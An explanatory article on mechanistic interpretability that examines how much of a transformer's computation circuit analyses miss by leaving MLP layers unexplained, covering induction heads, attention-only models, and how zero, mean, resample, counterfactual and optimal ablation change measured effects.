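# How much model computation is lost when circuit analyses leave MLP layers unexplained

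## What it means to leave an MLP layer unanalysed

Circuit analysis explains a behaviour of a neural network by finding the parts that produce it and working out what each part contributes. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research aimed at reverse engineering trained networks. Researchers first applied it to image-recognition models, and from about 2021 to transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

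A transformer is built mainly from attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which many papers call feed-forward layers. Many well-known circuits include only attention heads. The MLP layers hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer block, and these analyses leave them running without explaining what they do. How much computation that leaves out depends on the task and on what one counts.

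### The block and its weights

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At every token position it keeps a vector of $d$ numbers, which starts as that token's embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added.

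A block is one attention layer and then one MLP layer. If $x$ is the residual stream on entering the block, then (leaving aside biases and the normalisation step before each layer)

$$x' = x + \sum_h h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + W_{out}\, g(W_{in}\, x')$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads. A head moves information between positions. For each position $i$ it computes a set of weights $A_{ij}$ over the current and earlier positions $j$, its attention pattern, and adds to position $i$ a weighted sum of what it finds at those positions. After the last block an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the stream at the final position into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

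The last term of the equation is the MLP. It works on one position at a time and has no access to the others, so anything it needs from earlier in the sentence has to arrive through a head. $W_{in}$ expands the vector to a greater width, usually $4d$; the nonlinear function $g$ then acts on each of the resulting numbers separately; and $W_{out}$ brings the result back to $d$ numbers. The units in the wide middle are the neurons. (Four times $d$ is still the typical width that *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives.)

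One can also write the MLP as a sum over its neurons, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, did:

$$W_{out}\, g(W_{in}\, x) = \sum_i g(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

with $k_i$ the $i$-th row of $W_{in}$ and $v_i$ the $i$-th column of $W_{out}$. Each neuron has one direction that it responds to and one direction that it adds. This looks like a promising start on an explanation, but the sums are long. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical piece of text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer.

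An MLP layer has twice as many weights as an attention layer. An attention layer has four matrices (queries, keys, values and outputs), each $d \times d$ with all heads combined, for a total of $4d^2$ weights. In the MLP layer, $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ have $4d^2$ weights each, for a total of $8d^2$. GPT-2 small, which much of this literature studies, has $d = 768$, so each attention layer has about 2.4 million weights and each MLP layer about 4.7 million. Over its twelve blocks, the attention layers have about 28 million weights and the MLP layers about 57 million.

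The two-thirds figure is therefore the MLPs' share of the weights in the blocks. GPT-2 small also has an embedding matrix for some 50,000 tokens, which adds about 38 million weights, so the MLPs hold a little under half of the whole model's weights. Elhage and colleagues say that less than the remaining third of the blocks' weights can be understood without the MLPs, because many attention heads take their input from MLPs or pass their output to them.

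### Why heads expand into paths and neurons do not

The reason heads got so much more attention than MLPs is partly mathematical. Take a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP. Let $t_j$ be the vector that marks which token stands at position $j$, $W_E$ the embedding matrix, and $W_{OV}^h$ the matrix that head $h$ applies to whatever it moves. Multiplying everything out gives the logits at position $i$ as

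$$W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j .$$

Every term is a path from an input token to the output. The first runs straight down the residual stream and can only represent which token tends to follow the current one ("Obama" after "Barack"). Each of the others passes through one head, and its matrix product is a fixed table that lists, for any token the head might attend to, how much each candidate for the next token goes up or down. Each table has about 2.5 billion entries, all of which can be inspected.

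The attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ depend nonlinearly on the tokens, so Elhage and colleagues run the model twice. They record every attention pattern on the first run and fix the patterns at those values on the second, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. The patterns then need their own explanation, which a similar expansion of the attention scores can supply. The same method works with more layers. Two attention layers of 12 heads each give one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 paths through one head in each layer, for a total of 169 terms.

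Every step of that expansion relies on the fact that a linear map applied to a sum equals the sum of the map applied to each part. The function $g$ in an MLP does not have this property. Suppose for simplicity that $g$ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and that a neuron receives 3 along one path and −2 along another. Its output is 1, but the first path alone would have produced 3 and the second 0. The output depends on the two paths together, and there is no general way to divide it between them. The same is true of GPT-2's neurons, which use a smoother function called the GeLU.

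The expansion can still be applied on either side of the neurons. In a one-block model, $W_{in} W_E$ shows how each token raises or lowers each neuron's input, a similar product does the same for tokens that arrive through an attention head, and $W_U W_{out}$ shows how each neuron affects the logits. With several MLP layers, tracing how neurons feed other neurons requires some idea of what the individual neurons represent. Elhage and colleagues had made little progress in understanding individual neurons.

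One could also freeze the neurons. The GeLU multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, so recording that factor for every neuron would give back a linear model for that prompt. For GPT-2 small, this means recording 36,864 numbers at every token position, compared with 144 attention patterns for the whole prompt. But recording the factors doesn't explain why they have those values, which is most of what one wants to know about the MLPs.

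### Three prompts and the tools for testing a circuit

Three tasks come back again and again in this literature, and they make very different demands on the MLPs.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right completion is "Mary", the indirect object, so the model only has to copy a name already in the sentence. It gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

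Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model should favour two-digit endings above 32, so it can't answer correctly by copying the 32 from the prompt.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave GPT-2 XL prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't contain that word, so the association has to come from the model's weights.

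To find out whether a component matters for such a task, researchers ablate it, meaning they replace its output with a reference value and see how much worse the model does. The reference value can be zero, an average, or the component's output on another prompt, and this choice can change the result a good deal. The component's total effect is the full change, including any that comes through later components. Its direct effect is only the part that it adds straight to the output. Meng and colleagues use "total effect" differently, for the drop in the right answer's probability after they add noise to the whole subject of the sentence.

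Path patching separates such effects. Researchers run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, then rerun it on the original, swapping in the component's output from the altered prompt along chosen routes only. Hanna and colleagues changed the start year from 1732 to 1701. To measure the direct effect of the MLP in layer 10 (they number layers from 0 to 11), they fed its "1701" output into the final logits while layer 11 still received its "1732" output. Any change in the prediction then comes from what MLP 10 adds directly to the logits, not from layer 11's response to it.

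This needs no linearity, which is why it works in models with MLPs. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, show the general form with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to its input. Written out in full, with a separate copy of the input for every path, it is

$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

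We can now put the altered input into any of the four copies and leave the others unchanged. But $x_2$ and $x_3$ are still combined inside $f_1$. If $f_1$ is an MLP, the test shows whether a path through it matters, but not what $f_1$ computes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state that finding the parts that matter "does not consider what computations they perform".

Researchers can also include MLP computation in how they define a path. When Wang and colleagues measured the direct effect of one head on another, they held all other heads fixed but recomputed the MLPs in between. They therefore counted anything those MLPs did to the signal as part of the connection between the two heads.

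The usual score for a whole circuit is faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains after researchers ablate the components outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads scored 87%.

### Four ways of not explaining an MLP

The most thorough way to leave MLP layers out of an analysis is to train a model without them. Elhage and colleagues did this for most of their 2021 paper and called it "a major weakness" of the work. No MLP computation is missing from an analysis of such an attention-only transformer, but an ordinary model trained with MLPs may not do the same thing in the same way.

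One can also take an ordinary model and leave its MLPs running while testing a circuit of heads. Wang and colleagues obtained the 87% this way, ablating heads outside their circuit without intervening on the MLPs. The score therefore measures how well 26 heads perform with the help of twelve complete MLP layers. It does not measure what the MLPs contribute, because they run in both the full model and the test.

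Hanna and colleagues did put MLPs into their circuit, each as a single node, alongside a handful of heads. An MLP in that position is a black box as long as the analysis uses its output without explaining how the layer computes it. This is a good deal better than leaving it running, since the node has to earn its place by its effect on the task, and one can examine what goes in and what comes out. (They also went some way into MLP 10, neuron by neuron.)

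A later approach replaces the MLP's activations with features. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite a vector of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, ideally entries that a person can recognise. A transcoder learns to imitate the MLP's whole map from input to output in a similarly sparse form. Neither reproduces the original perfectly, so the analyst adds the difference back as an error term. This preserves the model's original computation and lets the analyst measure the size of the unexplained part of the MLP.

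### What "lost" can mean

The amount a circuit analysis loses by leaving an MLP unexplained can mean any of three quantities. The first is the share of the model's weights that the analysis never examines. This is the easiest to compute, but it is the same for every task, which is a reason not to rely on it. The second is the share of the causal effect on a particular task, measured by how much worse the model does when the MLP is ablated or its paths are patched. The third is the share of the behaviour that has been given a mechanism, meaning an account of how the output follows from the input that can be checked against the weights. This is what most people want from an explanation, but it is much harder to express as a number.

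Measures of an MLP layer's importance can differ widely, as they do for MLP 10 of GPT-2 small on the year task. The layer holds 5.6% of the weights in the model's blocks. Performance fell by 56% when Hanna and colleagues patched its direct path to the logits, and by 16% when they patched its route through MLP 11 in a separate test. Yet most of its 3,072 neurons made almost no difference when patched one at a time. Hanna and colleagues showed that the layer raises the probability of years later than the start year, and that ten of its neurons together produce a rough version of that pattern. They write that they "cannot provide a conclusive answer" on how the MLPs compute the comparison.

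An account of the year task that left out MLP 10 would omit a twentieth of the weights and lose more than half of the performance. If the account instead included MLP 10 without analysing its internal computation, it would keep all of the layer's causal effect but still leave most of how the model compares two numbers unexplained.

Even the causal figures overlap, so they are not shares of a fixed total. The direct and indirect effects that Hanna and colleagues report for MLPs 8, 9 and 10 add up to 185%, because MLP 8 acts partly through MLPs 9 and 10 and the same drop in performance is counted more than once. Anyone who claims that "the MLPs account for 60% of this behaviour" should also state which paths they patched and what values they patched in.

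## How far findings from attention-only transformers carry over to models with MLPs

Because their one- and two-layer models had no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues could account for nearly everything the models did. They found that the paths through the heads of a one-layer model amount to a large set of "skip-trigrams", in which a head at the current token attends to an earlier token and raises the probability of a particular next token. For example, if "keep" occurs earlier in the text, a head may raise the probability of "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". Because the weights that decide where the head attends are separate from those that decide what it outputs, the same head must also raise the probability of "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at". Errors of this kind were common. Most heads, 10 of 12, copied, meaning that attending to a token mainly made that same token more likely.

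Elhage and colleagues compare this kind of understanding to knowing how to query a large database. No hidden algorithm remains, but the tables are too big for anyone to hold in mind.

Adding a second layer lets attention heads take the output of the first-layer heads as input. The two-layer model used this mainly to form induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text.

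### The induction head, step by step

Suppose token A was followed by token B earlier in a text, and A has just appeared again. In a story about the Dursleys, A might be "urs" and B "leys". The model should predict B, and two heads in different layers work together to produce that prediction.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and copies across information about the token there. The residual stream at B's position now holds the information that A came before it.
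2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second A compares the current token with every earlier position. What it compares against is the information that the previous-token head wrote, so each position stands for the token before it. The best match is B's position, because A precedes it.
3. The induction head copies what it finds there, which raises the logit of B.

One layer isn't enough, because a head computes its attention to a position only from the contents of that position and the current one. Without the earlier head, B's position would contain no information about A. Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, after the "keys" that the second head matches against. They tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which tokens usually go together doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places.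 Their later correction showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the account above is the minimal version.

None of these steps requires an MLP, so the induction head is about the most likely finding to carry over to models with MLPs. Elhage and colleagues expected it to carry over, and reported that large models form many induction heads. But in February 2023, Chris Olah, who led the project, still called the lack of progress on MLPs the paper's biggest weakness.

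### Which evidence is causal

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made the much larger claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting tokens better the more text it has already seen, and measured it as the loss (prediction error) at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th.

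"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models, including small transformers with one to six layers, some attention-only and some with MLPs, and six larger models with MLPs, the largest of which had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning jumped early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, and induction heads formed in the same window. This score is the loss at the 50th token of the context minus the loss at the 500th, so 0.4 nats means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position, as a geometric average.

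The coincidence in timing is striking, but it is only a correlation. Models may first learn to combine layers at that point, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms that account for much of the effect. The evidence is also coarser for the large models, which had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots each, compared with 200 for the small ones.

Olsson and colleagues therefore intervened as well. In one experiment they changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key of the current token with that of the token before it:

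$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that the head learns, and $\sigma$ maps it to between 0 and 1. This gives the head information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. With this change, one-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, acquired it, and two-layer models acquired it earlier. The result suggests that induction is the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, but it does not rule out other mechanisms in bigger models.

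The strongest evidence came from ablation. Olsson and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the loss on 10,000 pieces of text, for every snapshot of the small models. In the main results, they held the attention patterns of all later heads at their original values. Ablating a head this way removes the information it passes on to be copied, but not its influence on where later heads attend. A previous-token head can therefore look unimportant even though the induction heads depend on it. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads.

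They did not run ablations on the large models, where the cost was too high. They graded their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models with MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

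"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as weaker for small models with MLPs than for attention-only models of the same size. In an attention-only model, in-context learning is essentially a sum of the heads' contributions, so removing one head shows roughly how much it contributed. This no longer holds in a model with MLPs. Suppose a neuron fires only when two heads have both written to the residual stream. Removing either head silences the neuron, so each ablation attributes the neuron's whole effect to the removed head and none of it to the MLP. Olsson and colleagues call their ablations "only suggestive for the MLP case". The study ran more than 50,000 ablations, all on attention heads rather than MLPs.

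### The same heads, but perhaps not the same mechanism

Whether the finding about induction heads carries over to models with MLPs depends on which claim is meant: that the heads exist in those models, that they work the same way as in attention-only models, or that they account for as much of the behaviour.

It is well established that induction heads exist in models with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues found them in all their models with more than one layer. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum reported finding candidates in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two publicly available model families with MLPs. When a paragraph was repeated, one head in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL attended, for virtually every token, to the token that had followed it the first time.

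But all of these searches defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head is any head that attends to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). The 2021 account described a mechanism consisting of a previous-token head, K-composition, and weights that match and copy tokens. Olsson and colleagues changed the definition because weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLPs. They checked that the behavioural scores agree with the weights, but they did the check for both prefix matching and copying in small attention-only models, where the mechanism was already known.

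A head can meet the behavioral definition of an induction head without using K-composition. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of such heads in GPT-2. In a sequence A B … A, an earlier head at the second A attends to the first A and copies its position rather than its identity. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. A test with repeated random tokens does not distinguish these heads from ones that use K-composition.

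Larger models also contain induction heads that do more than repeat text. When the 40-layer model translates a sentence into French or German, one head attends to the word in the earlier version whose translation should come next. This head scores 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, and it doesn't always directly make the right word more likely. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output further. Most induction heads in their 24- and 40-layer models sit in the first half of the network, so at least half of the MLP layers come after them and could take part. Studying attention-only models can't reveal what those layers do to the signal. Olsson and colleagues say they could not reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLPs.

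Even without MLPs, the simple account is not complete. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a test on two-layer attention-only models in another comment on the paper. He replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the loss caused by ablating the head this recovered. For the previous-token head the answer was 99%. For the induction head, a pattern that attends only to exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's effect therefore came from attention that neither rule describes. (Later work tested induction heads more strictly with causal scrubbing.)

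### The share of behaviour: few-shot learning

The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning has carried over less well to models with MLPs. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with another kind of head in 12 language models with MLPs, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The main measure was few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers a new case correctly after seeing ten worked examples of the task.

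The rival candidates are function-vector heads, whose output represents which task the examples demonstrate. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then ran the model on prompts with the answers shuffled among the examples, which made the examples useless, and replaced the head's output with that average. A head's function-vector score measures how much this replacement raised the model's score for the right answer.

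The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap at all in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But the two scores were correlated, with function-vector heads typically at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating the strongest induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry function vectors.

When Yin and Steinhardt ignored the overlap, ablating induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads, though less than ablating function-vector heads. They then repeated the test while sparing the top 2% of the other group. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then did about as much damage as ablating random ones. Ablating function-vector heads still reduced accuracy badly, and the gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size. In the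 smallest model, the two had similar effects.

This contradicts the 2022 result less than it seems to. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though by a smaller margin in larger models. In models below 160 million parameters, neither kind mattered more than random heads, which is harder to reconcile with the "strong, causal" grade for small models with MLPs. Yin and Steinhardt describe the earlier evidence as coming from attention-only models of one to three layers. That description is too narrow, since the 2022 study included models of up to 13 billion parameters, but its ablations stopped at six layers.

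Induction heads help models use long contexts, but they are not the main driver of few-shot learning in the larger models tested. This difference from attention-only models cannot be attributed to MLPs alone, because the 12 models, all of which have MLPs, also differ from the attention-only ones in size and training data.

The function-vector result leaves the MLPs' share of the computation unknown for another reason. In a further experiment, Yin and Steinhardt summed the average outputs of the function-vector heads for a task and added the total to the residual stream a third of the way through the model's layers. In most models, this restored most of the accuracy on prompts with shuffled answers. Suppose the task is to give a word's opposite. The added vector is an average over many prompts, so it is the same whether the word is "hot" or "early" and can't contain the answer to either. "Cold"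 and "late" must come from other heads or from MLPs, which the study did not examine. An account of the function-vector heads therefore explains how the model identifies the task, but not how it carries it out.

### Solving a task without MLPs

Researchers can also ask whether a task needs MLPs at all. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny attention-only models on a symbolic version of the indirect-object task. Each input has a start marker, three names and a marker that prompts the answer. The correct answer is the name that appears once, which is "Mary" for "John Mary John" and "John" for "John Mary Mary". The task uses six names, and the residual stream has eight dimensions.

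A single layer with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. With two heads, the same single layer solved the task perfectly. The output of one head lay mostly along the sum of the two names' directions, and that of the other mostly along their difference. Writing $c$ for the correct name and $w$ for the wrong one, the two outputs add up to roughly

$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c$$

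and the wrong name cancels out. (The separation is not perfect, since the second head also has a component along the sum.)

The result proves that attention alone can solve this version of the task, but it is a very easy version. The repeated name is always third, so a model could add the first two names and subtract the third: John + Mary − John = Mary. This calculation is linear, so it doesn't require an MLP. The task also has only 60 possible inputs, and every training batch contained all of them, so the perfect score doesn't show whether the model can handle new names or sentences. When Adhikari trained the model without information about position, accuracy fell to about 70%.

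This doesn't show that GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects the same way, or that it does so without its MLPs. Its circuit looks quite different, with 26 heads that pass information through several stages. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complex than a task requires because those models must do many things at once. That is plausible, but comparing these two models can't test it, because they also differ in depth, vocabulary, training text and the presence of MLPs.

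A second case is the docstring circuit, which Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak described in 2023. It fills in argument names in the documentation of Python functions, in a four-layer attention-only model. This task is closer to real text than six symbolic names, but this model also had no MLPs that could do part of the computation.

### Rewriting MLPs as attention heads

Huben and Morris (2023) proved in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* that an attention head can do exactly what an MLP neuron does, given a suitable activation function. This seems to remove the difficulty, because one could convert any model with such an activation function into an attention-only transformer and analyse it with the methods above.

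The proof works for the SiLU, a function that multiplies its input $z$ by $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Take a neuron that responds to direction $k$ and adds direction $v$, and let $z = k \cdot x$ be its input. Now add one extra "bias" token to the text, and build a head that may attend only to the current position and to that token. Give the current position an attention score of 0 and the bias token a score of $-z$. Attention weights are the exponentials of the scores, scaled to sum to 1, so the current position receives

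$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0} + e^{-z}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} = \sigma(z).$$

If the head copies $z v$ from the current position and nothing from the bias token, its output is $\sigma(z)\, z\, v$, which is the neuron's output, so one head replaces one neuron. For the GeLU used in GPT-2, the match is approximate because a rescaled SiLU differs from the GeLU by up to about 0.02.

Huben and Morris present converting each MLP neuron into an attention head as a way to apply attention-only methods to MLP layers. In practice, this relabels the neurons without explaining them. GPT-2 small would go from 144 heads to 37,008. An ordinary head's attention pattern shows which earlier token it draws on, but each new head attends only to its own position and the bias token, so its pattern just shows how strongly the neuron fired. Freezing these patterns is the same as freezing the neurons, and explains no more.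 The model can again be expanded into paths, but two neighbouring MLP layers alone would contribute more than nine million paths through one neuron in each.

The induction head was easy to understand because researchers could multiply its weights out into tables over tokens, which showed that it matches and copies tokens. Being an attention head was not enough by itself. To explain a neuron rewritten as an attention head, one still has to work out what direction $k$ represents in a residual stream built up by earlier heads and MLPs, as one did before the rewriting.

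## Estimating an MLP's contribution with zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

It is easier to measure how much a model relies on an MLP layer than to explain what the layer computes, but the measurement depends on the value researchers substitute for the layer's output. This choice can change the measured loss severalfold.

### What each replacement removes

Let $A(x)$ be the MLP's output on a prompt $x$, and let $D$ be the distribution of prompts that the researchers test on. Ablation puts some other vector $a$ in place of $A(x)$, and everything after the layer then works from $a$. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the main options:

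| Ablation | Replacement $a$ | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Everything the layer adds | Nothing from the layer |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X'\sim D}[A(X')]$ | Whatever varies between prompts in $D$ | The layer's average output on $D$ |
| Resample | $A(X')$, with $X'$ drawn at random from $D$ | Information about this prompt | A normal output, but for another prompt |
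| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is an edited copy of $x$ | Whatever depends on the edited words | Whatever the two prompts have in common |
| Optimal | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{X\sim D}\, L(M_a(X), M(X))$ | Whatever varies between prompts in $D$ | The constant that does the least damage on $D$ |
| Noise | $A(x)+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ random | Some detail, depending on the size of $\varepsilon$ | A blurred version of the original |

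In the formula for optimal ablation, $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_a(X)$ is its prediction when the layer always outputs the constant $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. Li and Janson use the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The best constant has no closed-form formula, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

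Many papers also use "resample ablation" for the counterfactual version, such as the swap from 1732 to 1701 in the year task. Researchers usually add noise to the embeddings of some input words rather than to the MLP's output. Meng and colleagues, for example, added it to the embeddings of a sentence's subject.

Zero, mean, random resampling and optimal ablation all replace the layer's output with a value that doesn't depend on the prompt, so they remove all the information about the prompt in that output. Counterfactual ablation and noise remove only part of this information. The "1701" prompt still mentions a war and the same century, so swapping in the layer's output from that prompt tests only what the layer does with the last two digits.

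The mean also depends heavily on $D$. If every prompt in $D$ should be completed with a name, the mean output can still carry the information that a name comes next. An average over ordinary web text would mostly lack this information. Token position matters too. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 prompts at each token position separately, but they had to pool the late positions, because if only one prompt is long enough to reach a position, the mean there is just that prompt's own activation.

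### A worked example

Suppose an MLP writes a single number, $5+s$, where $s$ is $+1$ on the tested prompt and $-1$ on its counterfactual. The rest of the model contributes $-4$, and the logit difference is the sum of the two. On the tested prompt, the intact model's logit difference is $6-4=2$.

| Ablation | MLP output | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | – |
| Zero | 0 | −4 | 6 |
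| Mean of the two prompts | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Optimal (KL divergence) | about 4.8 | about 0.8 | about 1.2 |

Zero ablation measures what the model would lose without the layer. The loss of 6 includes both the constant 5 and the signal $s$.

Mean ablation replaces the MLP layer's output on this prompt with its average output across prompts and measures what the model loses. The constant part of the output stays, so the loss is only 1.

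The counterfactual loss of 2 is the part of the difference between the two prompts that passes through this layer. The intact logit differences are 2 and 0, so in this case the whole difference passes through it. If researchers instead took the replacement output from one of the two prompts at random, the loss would be 0 half the time and 2 the other half. The average would be 1, the same as with mean ablation, because the logit difference is linear in the layer's output.

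The result of optimal ablation depends on $L$. If $L$ were the squared error in the logit difference, the best constant would be the mean, 5. Li and Janson note that this holds whenever everything after the layer is linear. If $L$ is the KL divergence and there are only two possible answers, the best constant gives the first answer the average of the intact model's probabilities on the tested prompt (88%) and the counterfactual (50%). That average is 69%, which requires an output of about 4.8.

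We could also take the mean over a wider distribution. If the layer writes 2 on average over web text, mean ablation gives a logit difference of −2 and a loss of 4. Three papers could therefore correctly report losses of 6, 4 and 1 for this same layer.

### Losing information and getting the wrong information

Li and Janson argue that ablation does damage in two ways. It removes information about the prompt that later layers need (deletion), and the replacement gives those layers false information (which they call spoofing). With spoofing, later layers may process the prompt as if it were a different one, or they may receive contradictory signals that never occurred together in training.

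Two ablations can remove the same information about the input but produce very different losses. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs with different labels and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If an ablation removes that component's information and the classifier predicts as well as it can without it, it gives each label a probability of 50%, and its loss is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If the ablation instead substitutes the component's output for the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100%, and its loss is infinite.

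Mean ablation can also disrupt later layers. Suppose an MLP writes either $+1$ or $-1$, and later layers use only its absolute value. The mean is 0, a value those layers have never received, so the model may perform badly. Replacing the output with a constant $+1$ would do no harm, which correctly shows that the variation in the MLP's output didn't matter.

This is the reason for optimal ablation. Averaged over $D$, its loss can't be larger than that of zero, mean or random-resample ablation. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, so the search for the best constant already covers them. Random resampling gives an average over many constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Li and Janson conclude that any loss above the optimal one comes from spoofing. (This only holds on average and for the same $L$. On the single tested prompt in the worked example, the optimal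 constant did slightly worse than the mean.)

They then compared the methods on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, ablating each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers on its own:

| Ablation | Average loss (KL) | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
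| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the optimal-ablation loss was about a ninth of the zero-ablation loss. The rankings in the last column may matter more in practice, since researchers often use ablation to decide which components belong in a circuit. Zero ablation ranked the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, while optimal ablation's ranking was the closest to counterfactual ablation's.

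However, the average loss under optimal ablation was only 12% of the average under counterfactual ablation, so the two methods must differ far more for some components than the median suggests. The medians also mostly describe attention heads, because only 12 of the 156 components are MLP layers.

The loss measured with optimal ablation may also differ from the true loss. Li and Janson acknowledge that a tuned constant might activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, since many dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

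### Noise or another subject

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested whether the way researchers corrupt a prompt changes which MLP layers look important for recalling facts. They corrupted the prompt, restored some of the model's original activations and measured how much this recovered the correct answer, which is the reverse of ablation. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while removing it tests whether it is necessary.

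Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". One method added random noise to the subject's embeddings, with three times the spread of the embeddings themselves. The other replaced the subject with the one from the paired prompt. They then restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject.

The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, which was the original evidence that MLPs in the early-to-middle layers recall facts, but this peak was barely visible with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

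For addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, swapping the numbers produced a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did, so noise doesn't always exaggerate the role of MLPs. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda describe the effect of the corruption method as "rather unpredictable" and don't claim that the results with noise are illusory.

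Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms, based on evidence from attention heads in the indirect-object task. On normal prompts, the heads that copy the answer put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the repeated name, these heads split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring an earlier group of heads that steers the copying heads brought back the full logit difference after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise.

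Noise may also leave some information about the subject in its embeddings. Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings in GPT-2 XL with an optimised constant, which carries no information about the subject. The probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 8.7% with the constant and to 12.3% with noise.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever a suitable pair of prompts exists. I think that is reasonable for most purposes, but a swap only measures the effect of information that differs between the prompts. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks in European capitals. If an MLP contributes "this is a landmark in a European capital", its contribution is about the same on both prompts, so the swap can't detect it. Noise disrupts this shared information too, which could explain some of the difference between the two peaks.

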